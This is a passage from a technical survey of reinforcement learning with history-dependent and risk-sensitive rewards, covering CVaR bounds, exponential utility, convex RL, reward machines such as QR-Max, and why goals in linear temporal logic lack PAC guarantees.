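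Chen removed the smoothness condition in August 2026 without changing the algorithm. The new bound is

$$\sqrt{\frac{SAK}{\alpha}} + \frac{SAHK^{1/4} + S^2AH}{\alpha},$$

again up to constants and logarithms. The proof begins with the threshold $b = 0$, which scores exactly 0 because returns are never negative. The threshold $\hat b$ that the algorithm selects must score at least as well, so $\hat b - \hat V/\alpha \ge 0$, where $\hat V$ is the estimated shortfall. Since $\hat b \le 1$, the estimated shortfall is at most $\alpha$. A random quantity between 0 and 1 has a variance no larger than its mean, so the variance of the shortfall is at most $\alpha$ plus the estimation error. The earlier proof had used 1 as the bound on this variance.

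The result is optimal only for very long runs. Chen's conditions imply that the first term dominates once $K$ exceeds roughly both $S^2A^2H^4/\alpha^2$ and $S^3AH^2/\alpha$. With 10 states, four actions, 20 steps and $\alpha = 0.05$, that is about 100 billion episodes, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The theorem also assumes that the agent knows the reward distributions and only has to learn the transitions.

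### What dynamic programming can compute

Even for a fixed policy, the Bellman recursion cannot compute every statistic of the return. Rowland, Dadashi and colleagues (2019), in *Statistics and Samples in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, call a set of statistics Bellman closed if the values at the next states, together with the reward and the discount factor, determine the values at the current state. The mean is closed by itself. The mean and the second moment are closed together, since for a fixed reward $r$ and next return $G'$,

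$$\mathbb{E}[(r + \gamma G')^2] = r^2 + 2r\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[G'] + \gamma^2\,\mathbb{E}[(G')^2].$$

The median is not closed. Suppose the next state is $x$ with probability 0.4 and $y$ with probability 0.6, and the return from $x$ is always 0. If the return from $y$ is always 10, the overall median is 10. If the return from $y$ is 10 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, the median from $y$ is still 10, but the overall probability of 0 is 64%, so the overall median is 0.

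Rowland and colleagues prove that, with discounting, the only finite closed sets of statistics of the form $\mathbb{E}[h(G)]$ are in effect sets of moments, such as the first three. *Bellman Unbiasedness* (2024) adds that quantiles cannot belong to a closed set, whatever other statistics the algorithm tracks, but the maximum and minimum can.

Distributional reinforcement learning works around this by storing an approximation of the entire return distribution, often as a list of quantiles. *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (Marthe, Garivier and Vernade, 2023) bounds the error for $N$ quantiles and $H$ undiscounted steps by $H^2\Delta/(2N)$, where $\Delta$ is the range of a single reward. On a chain of 70 steps with 1,000 quantiles, the actual error was about half the bound. The corresponding error in CVaR can be $1/\alpha$ times as large. The approximation can also distort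 the mean. In a five-state example from Rowland and colleagues, two standard distributional methods chose the worse of two actions because they misestimated the mean returns.

### Why exponential utility is special

Optimizing a statistic is harder than computing it. Backward induction chooses, in each state, the action whose future return has the best score, regardless of what happened earlier. Marthe and colleagues (2023) show that this method gives an optimal policy in every MDP only if the score has two properties. The first is independence, because the choice in one state must not depend on what would have happened in another. The second is that adding the same constant to two returns never reverses their order, because the choice must not depend on the rewards already collected.

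Square-root utility has the first property but not the second. An agent that has collected nothing prefers a sure 4 to an equal chance of 0 or 10, since $\sqrt4 = 2$ and $\tfrac12\sqrt{10} \approx 1.58$. With 100 already collected, it prefers the gamble, whose expected utility is about 10.24, compared with 10.20 for the sure 4.

If the score is also continuous, independence makes it equivalent to an expected utility $\mathbb{E}[f(G)]$. The second property then requires $f(x+c)$ to rank all lotteries as $f(x)$ does, so the two can differ only in zero point and unit. Only linear and exponential functions satisfy this. Marthe and colleagues conclude that, without discounting and over a finite horizon, the only continuous objectives that backward induction can always optimize are equivalent to the mean or to

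$$U_\lambda(G) = \tfrac{1}{\lambda}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda G}\big].$$

The agent avoids risk when $\lambda$ is negative and seeks it when $\lambda$ is positive. As $\lambda$ approaches 0, the score approaches the mean. Storing the entire return distribution does not enlarge this class. Adding the accumulated return to the state does enlarge it, but backward induction then solves a different problem.

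The exponential also fits the axioms for Markov rewards if the discount may vary with the step. Let $\lambda = -k$ with $k > 0$, and let $G'$ be the return after a reward $r$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[1 - e^{-k(r+G')}\big] = \big(1 - e^{-kr}\big) + e^{-kr}\,\mathbb{E}\big[1 - e^{-kG'}\big].$$

The step therefore has a reward of $1 - e^{-kr}$ and multiplies the value of the future by $e^{-kr}$. In the coin example, an agent with this utility gambles if $k$ is below about 0.082 and takes the sure 4 if $k$ is above that. The agent makes the same choice before and after the coin flip. Vivek Borkar's version of Q-learning learns this objective without a model of the environment.

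With ordinary discounting, the agent has to use $\lambda\gamma^t$ at step $t$ instead of a fixed $\lambda$, because the return from that step onward is weighted by $\gamma^t$. The best policy then depends on the step number, and the agent becomes less averse to risk over time.

Few people can say which $\lambda$ describes their attitude to risk. Marthe and colleagues (2025) avoid this choice by computing the optimal policies for all values of $\lambda$ and then picking the one that does best on an easier measure, such as CVaR. Only finitely many policies are optimal for some $\lambda$, and in a randomly generated MDP, neighboring ones almost surely differ in a single action at one state and step. The method relies on a lower bound on CVaR:

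$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G) \;\ge\; \sup_{\lambda<0}\Big\{ U_\lambda(G) - \tfrac{1}{\lambda}\log\alpha \Big\}.$$

In the coin example, the bound is about 4.23 for the gamble and 4 for the sure payment. Maximizing the bound therefore selects the right plan, although the bound understates the gamble's true value of 5. In other tasks, maximizing it may miss the best plan, because optimal policies for an exponential utility do not depend on the accumulated return.

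### Concave functions of visit frequencies

Other objectives concern how often the agent visits each state. For example, an agent can explore by maximizing the entropy of its visits, to spread them evenly across states, or imitate a demonstrator by matching the demonstrator's visit frequencies. If $\rho$ lists the expected frequencies of all state-action pairs, an ordinary reward gives the linear objective $R \cdot \rho$. Convex reinforcement learning maximizes a concave function $F(\rho)$, or equivalently minimizes the convex function $-F(\rho)$.

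A fixed reward is usually not enough to express these objectives. In a problem with one state and two actions, entropy is highest when the agent chooses each action half the time. No fixed reward makes this the only optimal policy, because the agent always chooses the action with the higher reward, and if the rewards are equal, every policy is optimal.

Zahavy and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, turn the problem into a game with changing linear rewards. Any well-behaved concave function is the lowest of a family of linear ones:

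$$F(\rho) = \min_R \big[ R\cdot\rho - F_*(R) \big], \qquad F_*(R) = \min_{\rho} \big[ R\cdot\rho - F(\rho) \big].$$

One player chooses the reward $R$ to make the bracket on the left small, and the other chooses a policy to make it large. For each reward, the policy player faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. In the entropy example, the reward player assigns a higher reward to whichever action the agent has used less so far, and the average frequencies move toward one half.

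The guarantee applies to the average $\bar\rho$ of the frequencies over $K$ rounds. Let $\varepsilon_\pi$ and $\varepsilon_R$ be the average regrets of the two players, compared with their best fixed choices in hindsight, and let $\rho^*$ be optimal. Then

$$F(\bar\rho) \;\ge\; \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K \big[R_k\cdot\rho_k - F_*(R_k)\big] - \varepsilon_R \;\ge\; F(\rho^*) - \varepsilon_\pi - \varepsilon_R.$$

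The left inequality holds because no fixed reward would have lowered the average bracket by more than $\varepsilon_R$. The right inequality holds because always playing $\rho^*$ would have earned at least $F(\rho^*)$ against every reward. If both players use algorithms whose average regret shrinks like $1/\sqrt K$, the distance from the optimum shrinks at the same rate. The last policy alone may be far from optimal, but a memoryless policy that chooses actions in the proportions given by $\bar\rho$ achieves the frequencies in $\bar\rho$.

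Marthe and colleagues (2023) mention convex reinforcement learning as another route to objectives such as CVaR. However, the guarantee above doesn't cover maximizing the CVaR of the return, because CVaR is a convex function of the distribution over trajectories, and maximizing a convex function can leave an algorithm stuck at a local optimum. The threshold search avoids this because the objective is linear for each value of $b$.

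### One episode or the average of many

The frequencies in $\rho$ are averages over infinitely many episodes. *Convex Reinforcement Learning in Finite Trials* (Mutti et al., 2023) studies the case where only a few episodes count. The objective is then the expected value of $F$ applied to the frequencies that actually occur. For concave $F$, this is never more than $F$ applied to the expected frequencies, and can be much less.

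With one state, two steps and actions $a$ and $b$, the entropy of a single episode is 1 bit if the actions differ and 0 if they match, so maximizing its expected value is the two-action task. An agent that flips a coin to choose its first action and then repeats that action uses $a$ and $b$ equally often on average. The average frequencies therefore have the maximum entropy of 1 bit, but each episode has an entropy of 0. Under the convex objective, this rule scores the same as flipping a new coin at each step or following the rule "take the action not yet taken". Only the single-episode objective ranks the last rule above the other two.

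The gap shrinks as the frequencies are computed over more episodes. Over $n$ independent episodes, the observed frequencies typically differ from $\rho$ by an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt n$. If small changes in the frequencies cause proportionally small changes in $F$, the gap shrinks at least that fast. Using the average is therefore safe for a robot that explores the same building a thousand times, but not for one that explores a collapsed building once.

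### Welfare across several objectives

The same distinction arises when an agent serves several people. Suppose the robot that serves one of two people at each step makes ten visits a day, and welfare is the number of visits to the person who gets fewer.

| Rule | Welfare of the average | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Flip one coin each morning and help only that person | 5 | 0 |
| Flip a coin before each visit | 5 | 3.77 |
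| Alternate | 5 | 5 |

The welfare of the average is $W(\mathbb{E}[G_1], \mathbb{E}[G_2])$, where $G_1$ and $G_2$ are the returns for the two people, and the average welfare is $\mathbb{E}[W(G_1, G_2)]$. If the same two people live with the robot for years, the morning coin flip treats them equally in the long run, but if the robot meets two new people every day, one of them always gets nothing. Even for long-term residents, the welfare of the average may rate the coin flip too highly if each of them needs help every day.

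Skalse and Abate formally define such max-min goals as maximizing the minimum of the objectives' average returns. A coin flip before each visit, with no memory of past rewards, is already optimal for this goal. Their explanation of why these goals are difficult, that the best choice may depend on how much reward each objective has received so far, applies instead to maximizing the average of the minimum return.

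The two measures also need different algorithms. If $W$ is concave, the welfare of the average is a concave function of the visit frequencies, so the game with changing rewards applies. For the max-min goal, the reward player raises the weight of whoever has received less on average, and the policy player maximizes the weighted sum. The average welfare is an expected utility, so backward induction can optimize it once the state includes the running total for each objective, but these totals can make the state space very large. With five objectives that each give a reward of 0 or 1 at each of 20 steps, every original state may need $21^5$ copies, about 4 million.

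## Rewards that a known finite memory can track

Running totals can multiply the number of states by millions, but many history-dependent rewards need much less memory. The coffee robot only has to remember whether a request is open, which takes one bit. If the designer knows in advance what the agent must remember, and it fits in a finite memory, adding that memory to the state makes the reward Markov, and the standard guarantees apply again.

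### Rewards written in temporal logic

In 1996, Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove published a way to construct this memory automatically for planning problems, where the transition probabilities are known. As Thiébaux and colleagues describe it, the designer writes the rewarded behavior in a logic of the past. This logic adds two operators to ordinary logic. "Previously $f$" is true if $f$ was true one step ago. "$f$ since $g$" is true if $g$ was true at some point and $f$ has been true at every step after that. The coffee robot should earn a reward for a delivery if "no delivery since a request" was true one step earlier.

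One extra bit for each temporal operator is enough to evaluate such a formula, without storing the whole history. For example, "$f$ since $g$" is true now if $g$ is true now, or if $f$ is true now and the whole formula was true one step ago, so the extra bit only needs to store whether the formula was true at the previous step.

An MDP with these bits in its state is equivalent to the original NMRDP under three conditions:

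- Each state of the MDP is a copy of one original state and offers the same actions.
- From each copy, every transition of the original process leads to exactly one copy of the next state, with the same probability.
- The reward in each copy equals the reward that the original process pays for every history that leads there.

Each history then corresponds to exactly one path through the MDP, with the same probability and the same rewards. A memoryless policy for the MDP is therefore a history-dependent policy for the NMRDP with the same value, and an optimal policy for one gives an optimal policy for the other.

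Each bit can double the number of states, so planners have to balance the work of translating the task against the work of solving it. The 1996 method does a lot of work to find the smallest equivalent MDP. A 1997 method by the same three researchers translates quickly and leaves the solver to ignore irrelevant bits. Thiébaux and colleagues create states only when a search reaches them, which helps when a good plan visits a small part of the MDP. Their MDP is as small as it can be without looking ahead to states that the search might never reach.

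### Reward machines and the product

Learning algorithms more often use reward machines, which Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced in 2018. A reward machine has finitely many states, including a start state $z_0$. At each step, a labeling function $L(s,a)$ outputs an event $\sigma$, such as "someone requested coffee". The current machine state $z$ and the event determine the next machine state $\mu(z,\sigma)$ and the reward $r(z,\sigma)$.

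In the two-action task, the event is simply the action, and the machine needs three states besides the end of the episode:

| Machine state | If the agent plays $a$ | If the agent plays $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Go to "seen $a$", reward 0 | Go to "seen $b$", reward 0 |
| Seen $a$ | End, reward 0 | End, reward 1 |
| Seen $b$ | End, reward 1 | End, reward 0 |

The product of the environment and the machine is an MDP whose states are pairs $(s,z)$. Its transitions and rewards are

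$$P\big((s',z') \mid (s,z),a\big) = P(s' \mid s,a)\;\mathbf{1}\big[z' = \mu(z, L(s,a))\big], \qquad R\big((s,z),a\big) = r\big(z, L(s,a)\big),$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Both formulas depend only on the current pair and the action, so the product is an ordinary MDP. An agent that knows a deterministic machine can work out $z$ for itself by updating it after every event.

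Q-learning on the product converges under its usual conditions. With a memoryless table, the exploration policy that plays $a$ first in nine episodes out of ten led to the misleading values 0.1 and 0.9 at step 2. On the product, the agent keeps separate entries for "seen $a$" and "seen $b$", so the value of $b$ goes to 1 after $a$ and to 0 after $b$, however often the agent visits each entry. Without discounting, both actions at the start then have value 1, and at step 2 the greedy policy takes the action it has not yet taken.

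The machine in this example has as many states as there are histories before the last action, so it saves nothing over storing the history. It saves a lot in longer tasks. For example, if an episode has 20 steps and each action earns 1 when it differs from the one before, the same three states are enough, but the agent could face about a million different histories when choosing an action.

The agent can also learn faster by reusing its experience. Environment transitions don't depend on the machine state, so the agent can use one observed step from $s$ to $s'$ to learn about every $z$. If it knows the machine's rules, it can compute the reward and next machine state for each $z$ and update all the corresponding Q-table entries at once. In the two-action task, playing $b$ once updates the value of $b$ in all three machine states. Each update still has the right expected target for its entry,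 so the convergence argument still holds. Toro Icarte and colleagues call this method Q-learning for reward machines, or QRM.

### Learning the environment only once

Unlike Q-learning, Brafman and Tennenholtz's R-max algorithm estimates the transition probabilities. It treats a state-action pair as unknown until the agent has tried it a set number of times, and until then it gives the pair the highest possible value. The agent therefore either collects a high reward or reaches a pair it needs to learn about. On the product, however, R-max learns the same environment transitions again for every machine state.

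Trapasso, Iocchi and Patrizi (2025), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes*, remove this repetition with an algorithm called QR-Max. Their machine reads the next environment state $s'$ instead of a separate event, which gives

$$P(s',z' \mid s,z,a) = P(s' \mid s,a)\;P(z' \mid z,s').$$

QR-Max estimates the two factors separately. At each step, it does the following:

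1. It takes the action with the highest current value in $(s,z)$.
2. It adds the observed transition and environment reward to the record for $(s,a)$, and the machine's transition and reward to the record for $(z,s')$.
3. If either record has just reached its required number of visits, it marks that part as known and recomputes the values by value iteration.

An entry keeps its optimistic value until $(s,a)$ is known and the machine's response is known for every next state observed after $(s,a)$. A deterministic machine always responds to the same $(z,s')$ in the same way, so one observation of each pair is enough.

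Suppose there are 225 environment states, 4 actions and 10 machine states, and the agent needs 100 visits to estimate a random transition. On the product of environment and machine, R-max needs $225 \times 4 \times 10 \times 100 = 900{,}000$ visits. QR-Max needs $225 \times 4 \times 100 = 90{,}000$ for the environment and $225 \times 10 = 2{,}250$ for the machine, or 92,250 in total. This reduces the number of visits by a factor of almost 10, the number of machine states.

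The PAC guarantee for QR-Max limits how many steps the agent can take with a policy that is not $\varepsilon$-optimal. Let $m_E$ and $m_Z$ be the required visits for the environment and the machine, let $S$, $A$ and $Z$ be the numbers of environment states, actions and machine states, and let $U = SA\,m_E + SZ\,m_Z$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the number of such steps is at most of order

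$$\frac{HU}{p}\log\frac{U}{\delta}, \qquad H \approx \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\ln\frac{2R_{\max}}{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}, \qquad p = \frac{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}{2R_{\max}},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward for one step. The proof considers what happens when the current policy is not $\varepsilon$-optimal. If the agent were unlikely to reach anything unknown within $H$ steps, its estimates would be accurate enough to make the policy near-optimal. It must therefore have a probability of at least $p$ of reaching something unknown, and it can do that only $U$ times in total.

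The bound is too loose to predict performance. For 225 states, 4 actions, rewards up to 1, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the inequalities in the proof require roughly half a million visits to each state-action pair when $\varepsilon = 1$, which is a tenth of the highest possible value. Trapasso and colleagues use 39 in their experiments. The theorem explains why separate estimates save data, but it doesn't guarantee the quality of policies learned from so few visits.

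### The QR-Max experiments

The experiments use five grid maps and seven reward machines, with results for 17 of the 35 combinations. In a typical task, the agent must visit four locations in order, collect coffee and mail, and then go to the office. Moves sometimes go in the wrong direction, and touching a decoration ends the episode with a reward of −100. Training stops when a statistical test no longer detects a difference between the agent's returns and those of the optimal policy. This rule can stop a run too early by chance, but it applies to every method.

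The table shows the average number of training steps over five tasks on each of three maps. The methods marked "Yes" have access to the machine's rules and reuse each step for all machine states.

| Method | Knows the machine's rules | 12×9 map | 12×12 map | 15×15 map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | 485,000 | 978,000 | 1,820,000 |
| QRM | Yes | 137,000 | 283,000 | 480,000 |
| R-max | No | 137,000 | 308,000 | 568,000 |
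| R-max with reuse | Yes | 27,000 | 60,000 | 98,000 |
| QR-Max | No | 31,000 | 69,000 | 116,000 |
| QR-Max with reuse | Yes | 7,000 | 16,000 | 25,000 |

Estimating the environment only once makes QR-Max four to five times as fast as R-max on average, and about ten times on the longest task on the largest map. Knowing the machine's rules also speeds up the model-based methods. Trapasso and colleagues report a gain of 10 to 50 times, but these averages show a factor of 4 to 6, and only the longest task on each map reaches about 10.

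An agent that reuses experience still has to explore. On another map, using a nearby coffee machine earns a reward of 1 and using a distant one earns 1,000. QR-Max learned to use the distant machine in about 20,000 steps and R-max in 82,000, while QRM took 9.9 million. QRM explores by occasionally taking a random action, so it spent most of that time using the nearby machine.

QR-Max without reuse doesn't need the machine's rules, but it must observe the machine's state after every step, which is a strong assumption. In the earlier example, an agent that sees only the reward needs about 550 billion episodes to find the secret sequence of 20 actions. A machine for this task records how much of the sequence the agent has completed and whether it has made a mistake. An agent that sees this state notices a wrong action immediately. With four possible actions, it can make at most three wrong guesses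 per position, so it finds the sequence after at most 60 failed episodes. If the machine state is hidden and the rules are unknown, the agent has to infer the memory from its data, which QR-Max does not do.

Trapasso and colleagues also extend the method to continuous states by sorting similar states into bins with a hash function. In their tests, this version came close to the optimum in about 50 episodes, while a neural network trained with Q-learning needed more than 500. The binned version's PAC guarantee holds only if the states in each bin are close together and the environment changes smoothly between them. The hash function makes it likely, but not certain, that states in the same bin are close together.

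### Regret with reward machines

In a probabilistic reward machine, the event and the current machine state determine only the probabilities of the next machine state. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Probabilistic Reward Machines* (Lin and Zhang, 2024) describes a warehouse robot that finds its item not yet ready 20% of the time and the delivery point occupied 10% of the time. The product of the environment and the machine is still an MDP, but the agent can no longer calculate the machine state from the history and has to observe it.

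Lin and Zhang study episodes of $H$ steps in which the agent knows the machine's probabilities and rewards but not the environment's transitions. Over $T$ steps in total, their algorithm has regret of order

$$\sqrt{HSAT} + H^2S^2A^{3/2} + H\sqrt{T},$$

up to logarithmic factors. A generic algorithm on the product cannot guarantee better than $\sqrt{HZSAT}$. The leading term for Lin and Zhang's algorithm does not contain $Z$, which appears only inside a logarithm. It also matches a known lower bound once $T \ge H^3S^3A^2$, provided $SA \ge H$. With 10 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, that takes 128 million steps, or 6.4 million episodes.

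The improvement comes from averaging over the machine before measuring uncertainty. Let $V(z',s')$ be the estimated value of the next pair, and define

$$W(z,s,a,s') = \sum_{z'} P\big(z' \mid z, L(s,a,s')\big)\,V(z',s').$$

This is the expected value given that the environment has moved to $s'$. The agent already knows the machine's probabilities, so it only has to estimate $P(s' \mid s,a)$. The algorithm adds a bonus to each action for the uncertainty in this estimate, and the bonus shrinks with each visit to $(s,a)$, whatever state the machine is in. A large machine therefore requires little extra data, though value iteration still has to compute a value for every pair of environment state and machine state.

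*Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret* (Bourel, Jonsson and colleagues, 2024) studies tasks that never end, where the agent maximizes its average reward per step. The agent observes the machine state but has to learn the machine's transition probabilities. A mistake can lose a lot of reward because no new episode brings the agent back to the start. The bounds therefore depend on the diameter $D$ of the product, which is the longest expected travel time between any two of its states under the fastest policy for each trip. Let $E$ be the largest number of events that matter in any machine state.

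| Setting | Regret with the machine's structure | Regret of a generic method on the product |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes, known probabilistic machine | $\sqrt{HSAT}$ | $\sqrt{HZSAT}$ |
| Average reward, unknown probabilistic machine | $D\sqrt{(S^2A + Z^2E)\,T}$ | $DZS\sqrt{AT}$ |
| Average reward, deterministic machine | $\sqrt{c\,SAT}$ | $DZS\sqrt{AT}$ |

The entries omit logarithms and lower-order terms. With 225 states, 4 actions, 10 machine states and 5 relevant events, the factor multiplying $D\sqrt{T}$ is about 451 for a probabilistic machine and 4,500 for the generic method, again close to a factor of 10 apart.

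For deterministic machines, the constant $c$ replaces the diameter with a smaller measure of travel time. This measure is the longest travel time between product states whose machine states could come next from the present one. For each environment state, the largest value of this time over machine states is squared, and $c$ is the sum of these squares. Bourel and colleagues illustrate the difference with a machine whose states form a ring. If the ring has 100 states and moving by one position takes about 10 steps, reaching the opposite side takes about 500 steps, but the two neighbors of any state are only about 21 steps apart. An error in predicting the next step can delay the agent only by the shorter of these times.

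Bourel and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can guarantee regret below the order of $\sqrt{DSAT}$ for deterministic machines. The formula omits the number of machine states, but the theorem applies only if $D$ is at least about $6Z$, so a larger machine still raises the lower bound through longer travel times. They expect probabilistic machines to be harder than this bound indicates.

If the agent knows the reward, it can learn from a manageable amount of data even without a finite machine. Lin and Zhang give a method that first explores without any reward and then finds a near-optimal policy for whatever history-dependent reward the designer supplies. If no trajectory's total reward exceeds $G$, the number of episodes is of order $S^5A^3H^2G^2/\varepsilon^2$ plus a smaller term, which is polynomial in the episode length. The method relies on a lemma that bounds, for any reward, how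 much small errors in the transition estimates can change a policy's value. However, it assumes a planner that can find a good policy for the learned model, and for an arbitrary reward that planner may have to consider every possible history.

### Why most goals over infinite runs have no PAC guarantee

Designers can also state goals in linear temporal logic, which describes infinite runs with operators such as "always", "eventually", "next" and "until". For example, a pole-balancing robot should always keep the pole up, and a delivery robot should eventually reach its destination. The agent maximizes the probability that its run satisfies the formula. A finite automaton can track such a formula, but this does not ensure that the product construction restores the PAC guarantees here too.

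A linear temporal logic (LTL) formula is finitary if a fixed number of steps always settles whether it holds, as with "the pole stays up for the next 100 steps". *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that a formula has a learning algorithm with an efficient PAC guarantee in all finite environments if and only if it is finitary. For finitary formulas, the proof builds a product with rewards over a finite horizon and applies an existing PAC algorithm. For all other formulas, it uses pairs of environments that the agent cannot tell apart in time.

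Suppose an agent starts in a room with two buttons, and its task is to reach a goal eventually. One button opens a door to the goal with probability $p$ each time the agent presses it, and otherwise nothing happens. The other opens a door to a trap with the same probability. A second environment swaps the buttons. In either environment, an agent that keeps pressing the correct button reaches the goal with probability 1, and one that keeps pressing the other button never reaches it.

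Until a door opens, the agent has no evidence about which button is which, so its choice is wrong in at least one of the two environments at least half the time. The probability that no door opens in $N$ presses is $(1-p)^N$. To keep the probability of failure at or below $\delta$, the agent therefore needs $\tfrac12(1-p)^N \le \delta$, which gives

$$N \ge \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}.$$

For $\delta = 0.05$, this is about 2,300 presses if $p = 0.001$ and 2.3 million if $p$ is one in a million. A PAC guarantee must bound the number of samples in advance, using the numbers of states and actions, the accuracy and $\delta$. No such bound can work for every $p$, since $p$ can be arbitrarily small and still determine whether the agent succeeds.

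The result holds even if the agent can sample any transition from a simulator and use the whole history to choose its actions. The goal "never enter the trap" has the same problem in the same two environments. More generally, if a formula is not finitary, there is either a successful run that could still have failed after any number of steps or a failing run that could still have succeeded. Yang and colleagues use such a run to label the states of two environments like these, so that satisfying the formula amounts to pressing the right button.

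They also tested several published algorithms for temporal-logic goals on a version of this example, lowering $p$ from 0.1 to 0.001. As $p$ fell, the algorithms needed more samples to find a near-optimal policy 90% of the time. A developer who doesn't know $p$ therefore cannot tell when to stop training.

Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, independently prove that in general no PAC algorithm exists for safety goals ("never leave the safe states") or reachability goals ("eventually reach the target"). Their definition of PAC is more lenient in one respect, because it lets the algorithm keep learning forever as long as the number of times it proposes a poor policy stays within a bound fixed in advance.

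A discounted reward avoids the problem because events far in the future have little effect on its value. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 when the right door opens and $\gamma = 0.99$. If $p$ is one in a million, pressing the right button has a value of only about 0.0001, so choosing the wrong one makes little difference. Under the temporal-logic goal, the same mistake leaves the agent with no chance of success.

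### Ways to recover a guarantee

One option, which Littman and colleagues proposed in 2017, is to discount the logic itself so that distant events count for less. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) gives a general condition for such changes to work, showing that an objective has a PAC algorithm if a procedure can compute better and better approximations of its value. A discounted return meets this condition. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the first 917 steps determine the return to within 0.01. No fixed number of steps determines the value of "eventually reach the goal", since a run that hasn't reached the goal may still do so later.

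Discounting can change which policy is best. Suppose one route always succeeds after 200 steps, while another succeeds after 10 steps with probability one half and otherwise fails. The safe route is better under the original goal. With $\gamma = 0.99$, however, the safe route is worth about 0.13 and the risky one 0.45, so the agent takes the risky one. With $\gamma = 0.999$, the values are 0.82 and 0.50, and the agent takes the safe one. Several methods recover the original goal as a parameter like $\gamma$ approaches its limit, but how close it has to be depends on the environment, which the agent doesn't know. Yang and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that these relaxed goals have PAC guarantees for each fixed value of the parameter, but such a guarantee would not cover the original goal.

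The designer can instead keep the original goal and supply a lower bound on every nonzero transition probability. In 2014, Brázdil and colleagues gave an algorithm with a PAC guarantee that relies on such a bound. If the agent in the room knows that $p$ is at least 0.01, 230 presses are enough for 95% confidence. This works well for a board game with dice, where the designer can calculate the smallest probability. For a physical robot, the designer has to guess the probability of the rarest event that matters, and the guarantee fails if the probability of a part breaking is below the bound.

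A weaker guarantee requires no such knowledge. In 2019, Ashok and colleagues gave an algorithm for goals of the "eventually" type that stops after a set time and reports a bound on how far its policy could be from optimal. This bound can be as large as 1, in which case it is useless.

Translating the goal into an average reward avoids the distortion that discounting causes. In the example, the agent could earn 1 for every step it spends at the goal. Its long-run average is then 1 if it ever gets there and 0 if it doesn't, so maximizing the expected average is the same as maximizing the chance of success. In 2022, Kazemi and colleagues published a translation for a broad class of goals that includes all of linear temporal logic. Alur and colleagues note that some versions of Q-learning for average rewards converge in the limit under assumptions about the environment.

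But the translation does not make the goal easier to learn in bounded time, because the two environments with the swapped buttons are as hard to tell apart as before. The regret bounds of Bourel and colleagues don't apply either, because they require that the agent can get from every state of the product to every other, which rules out traps. If we add a way back from both the trap and the goal, the bounds apply, but the diameter grows in proportion to $1/p$, so the guarantee again depends on the rarest transition. A robot that must never fall down the stairs has no way back if it does fall, so the assumption excludes the failure that the goal is meant to prevent.

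## Learning the memory when it is unknown

An agent that neither knows a reward machine's rules nor observes its state faces a partially observed problem. If the machine is deterministic, the history still determines its state, as with the coffee robot, so the hard part is learning the rules.

### The combination lock

The task with one secret sequence of actions works like a combination lock. With $H$ steps, its machine needs only $H+2$ states, one for each number of correct actions so far and one for "made a mistake". Knowing that the machine is this small does not make it easier to learn, because every combination has a machine of the same size.

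With $A$ actions and all $A^H$ combinations equally likely, an agent opens the lock within $N$ episodes with probability at most $N/A^H$. For two actions, this gives:

| Steps | Machine states | Combinations | Episodes for a 50% chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 1,024 | 512 |
| 20 | 22 | about 1 million | about 524,000 |
| 30 | 32 | about 1.1 billion | about 537 million |
| 40 | 42 | about 1.1 trillion | about 550 billion |

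Therefore, no algorithm can have a PAC guarantee that holds for all hidden machines and is polynomial in the horizon and the numbers of states and actions. Intermediate rewards can remove this difficulty. If the lock gave a small reward for each correct action, the agent would notice every mistake immediately, as if it could see the machine's state.

### Membership and equivalence queries

The best-known method for recovering an automaton is the L* algorithm, which Dana Angluin published in 1987. It relies on a teacher that answers two kinds of query. For a membership query, the teacher reports whether a given sequence of events earns a reward. For an equivalence query, the teacher reports whether a proposed complete automaton is correct and, if it isn't, provides a counterexample, which is a sequence that the automaton misclassifies.

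In the coffee robot example, the events are "request", "delivery" and "wait". L* keeps a list of histories that represent different machine states, and a list of continuations that tell those states apart.

1. L* starts with the empty history. Membership queries reveal that no single event earns a reward, so it proposes a machine with one state that never pays.
2. The teacher replies with the counterexample "request, delivery".
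3. A delivery pays after a request but not at the start. L* therefore adds "request" as a second state and "delivery" as a test.
4. The history "request, delivery" has just earned a reward, but another delivery would not earn one. Neither existing state behaves this way, so L* adds a third.

| History | Reward now? | Reward after one more delivery? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | No | No |
| Request | No | Yes |
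| Request, delivery | Yes | No |

Adding one more event to any of these histories produces one of the same three rows. For example, "request, wait" has the same row as "request", so waiting leaves the request open. L* proposes this three-state machine, and the teacher accepts it after 17 membership queries and two equivalence queries.

For machines that output rewards, Rens, Raskin and colleagues (2020), in *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models*, give a bound of order $|I|^2 + |I|mn^2$ queries, where $|I|$ is the number of possible events, $n$ the number of machine states and $m$ the length of the longest counterexample. With 5 events, 10 states and counterexamples of 20 events, that is about 10,000 queries. This polynomial bound is compatible with the combination lock because the teacher supplies the counterexamples. When L* proposes a machine that never gives a reward, every counterexample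 contains the combination, so the teacher's answer reveals it. A real agent has no such teacher and must find counterexamples itself.

### Answering the queries by acting

Rens and colleagues let the agent answer its own queries. They assume it knows the environment's transition probabilities and can reset the environment at any time. For a membership query, the agent plans the policy with the highest probability $\alpha$ of producing the requested sequence, and starts over whenever the sequence goes wrong. The probability that it succeeds within $n$ attempts is $1-(1-\alpha)^n$. If each event happens as intended 60% of the time, the agent needs 22 attempts for a 95% chance of producing a sequence of 4 events, and about 82,000 for a sequence of 20.

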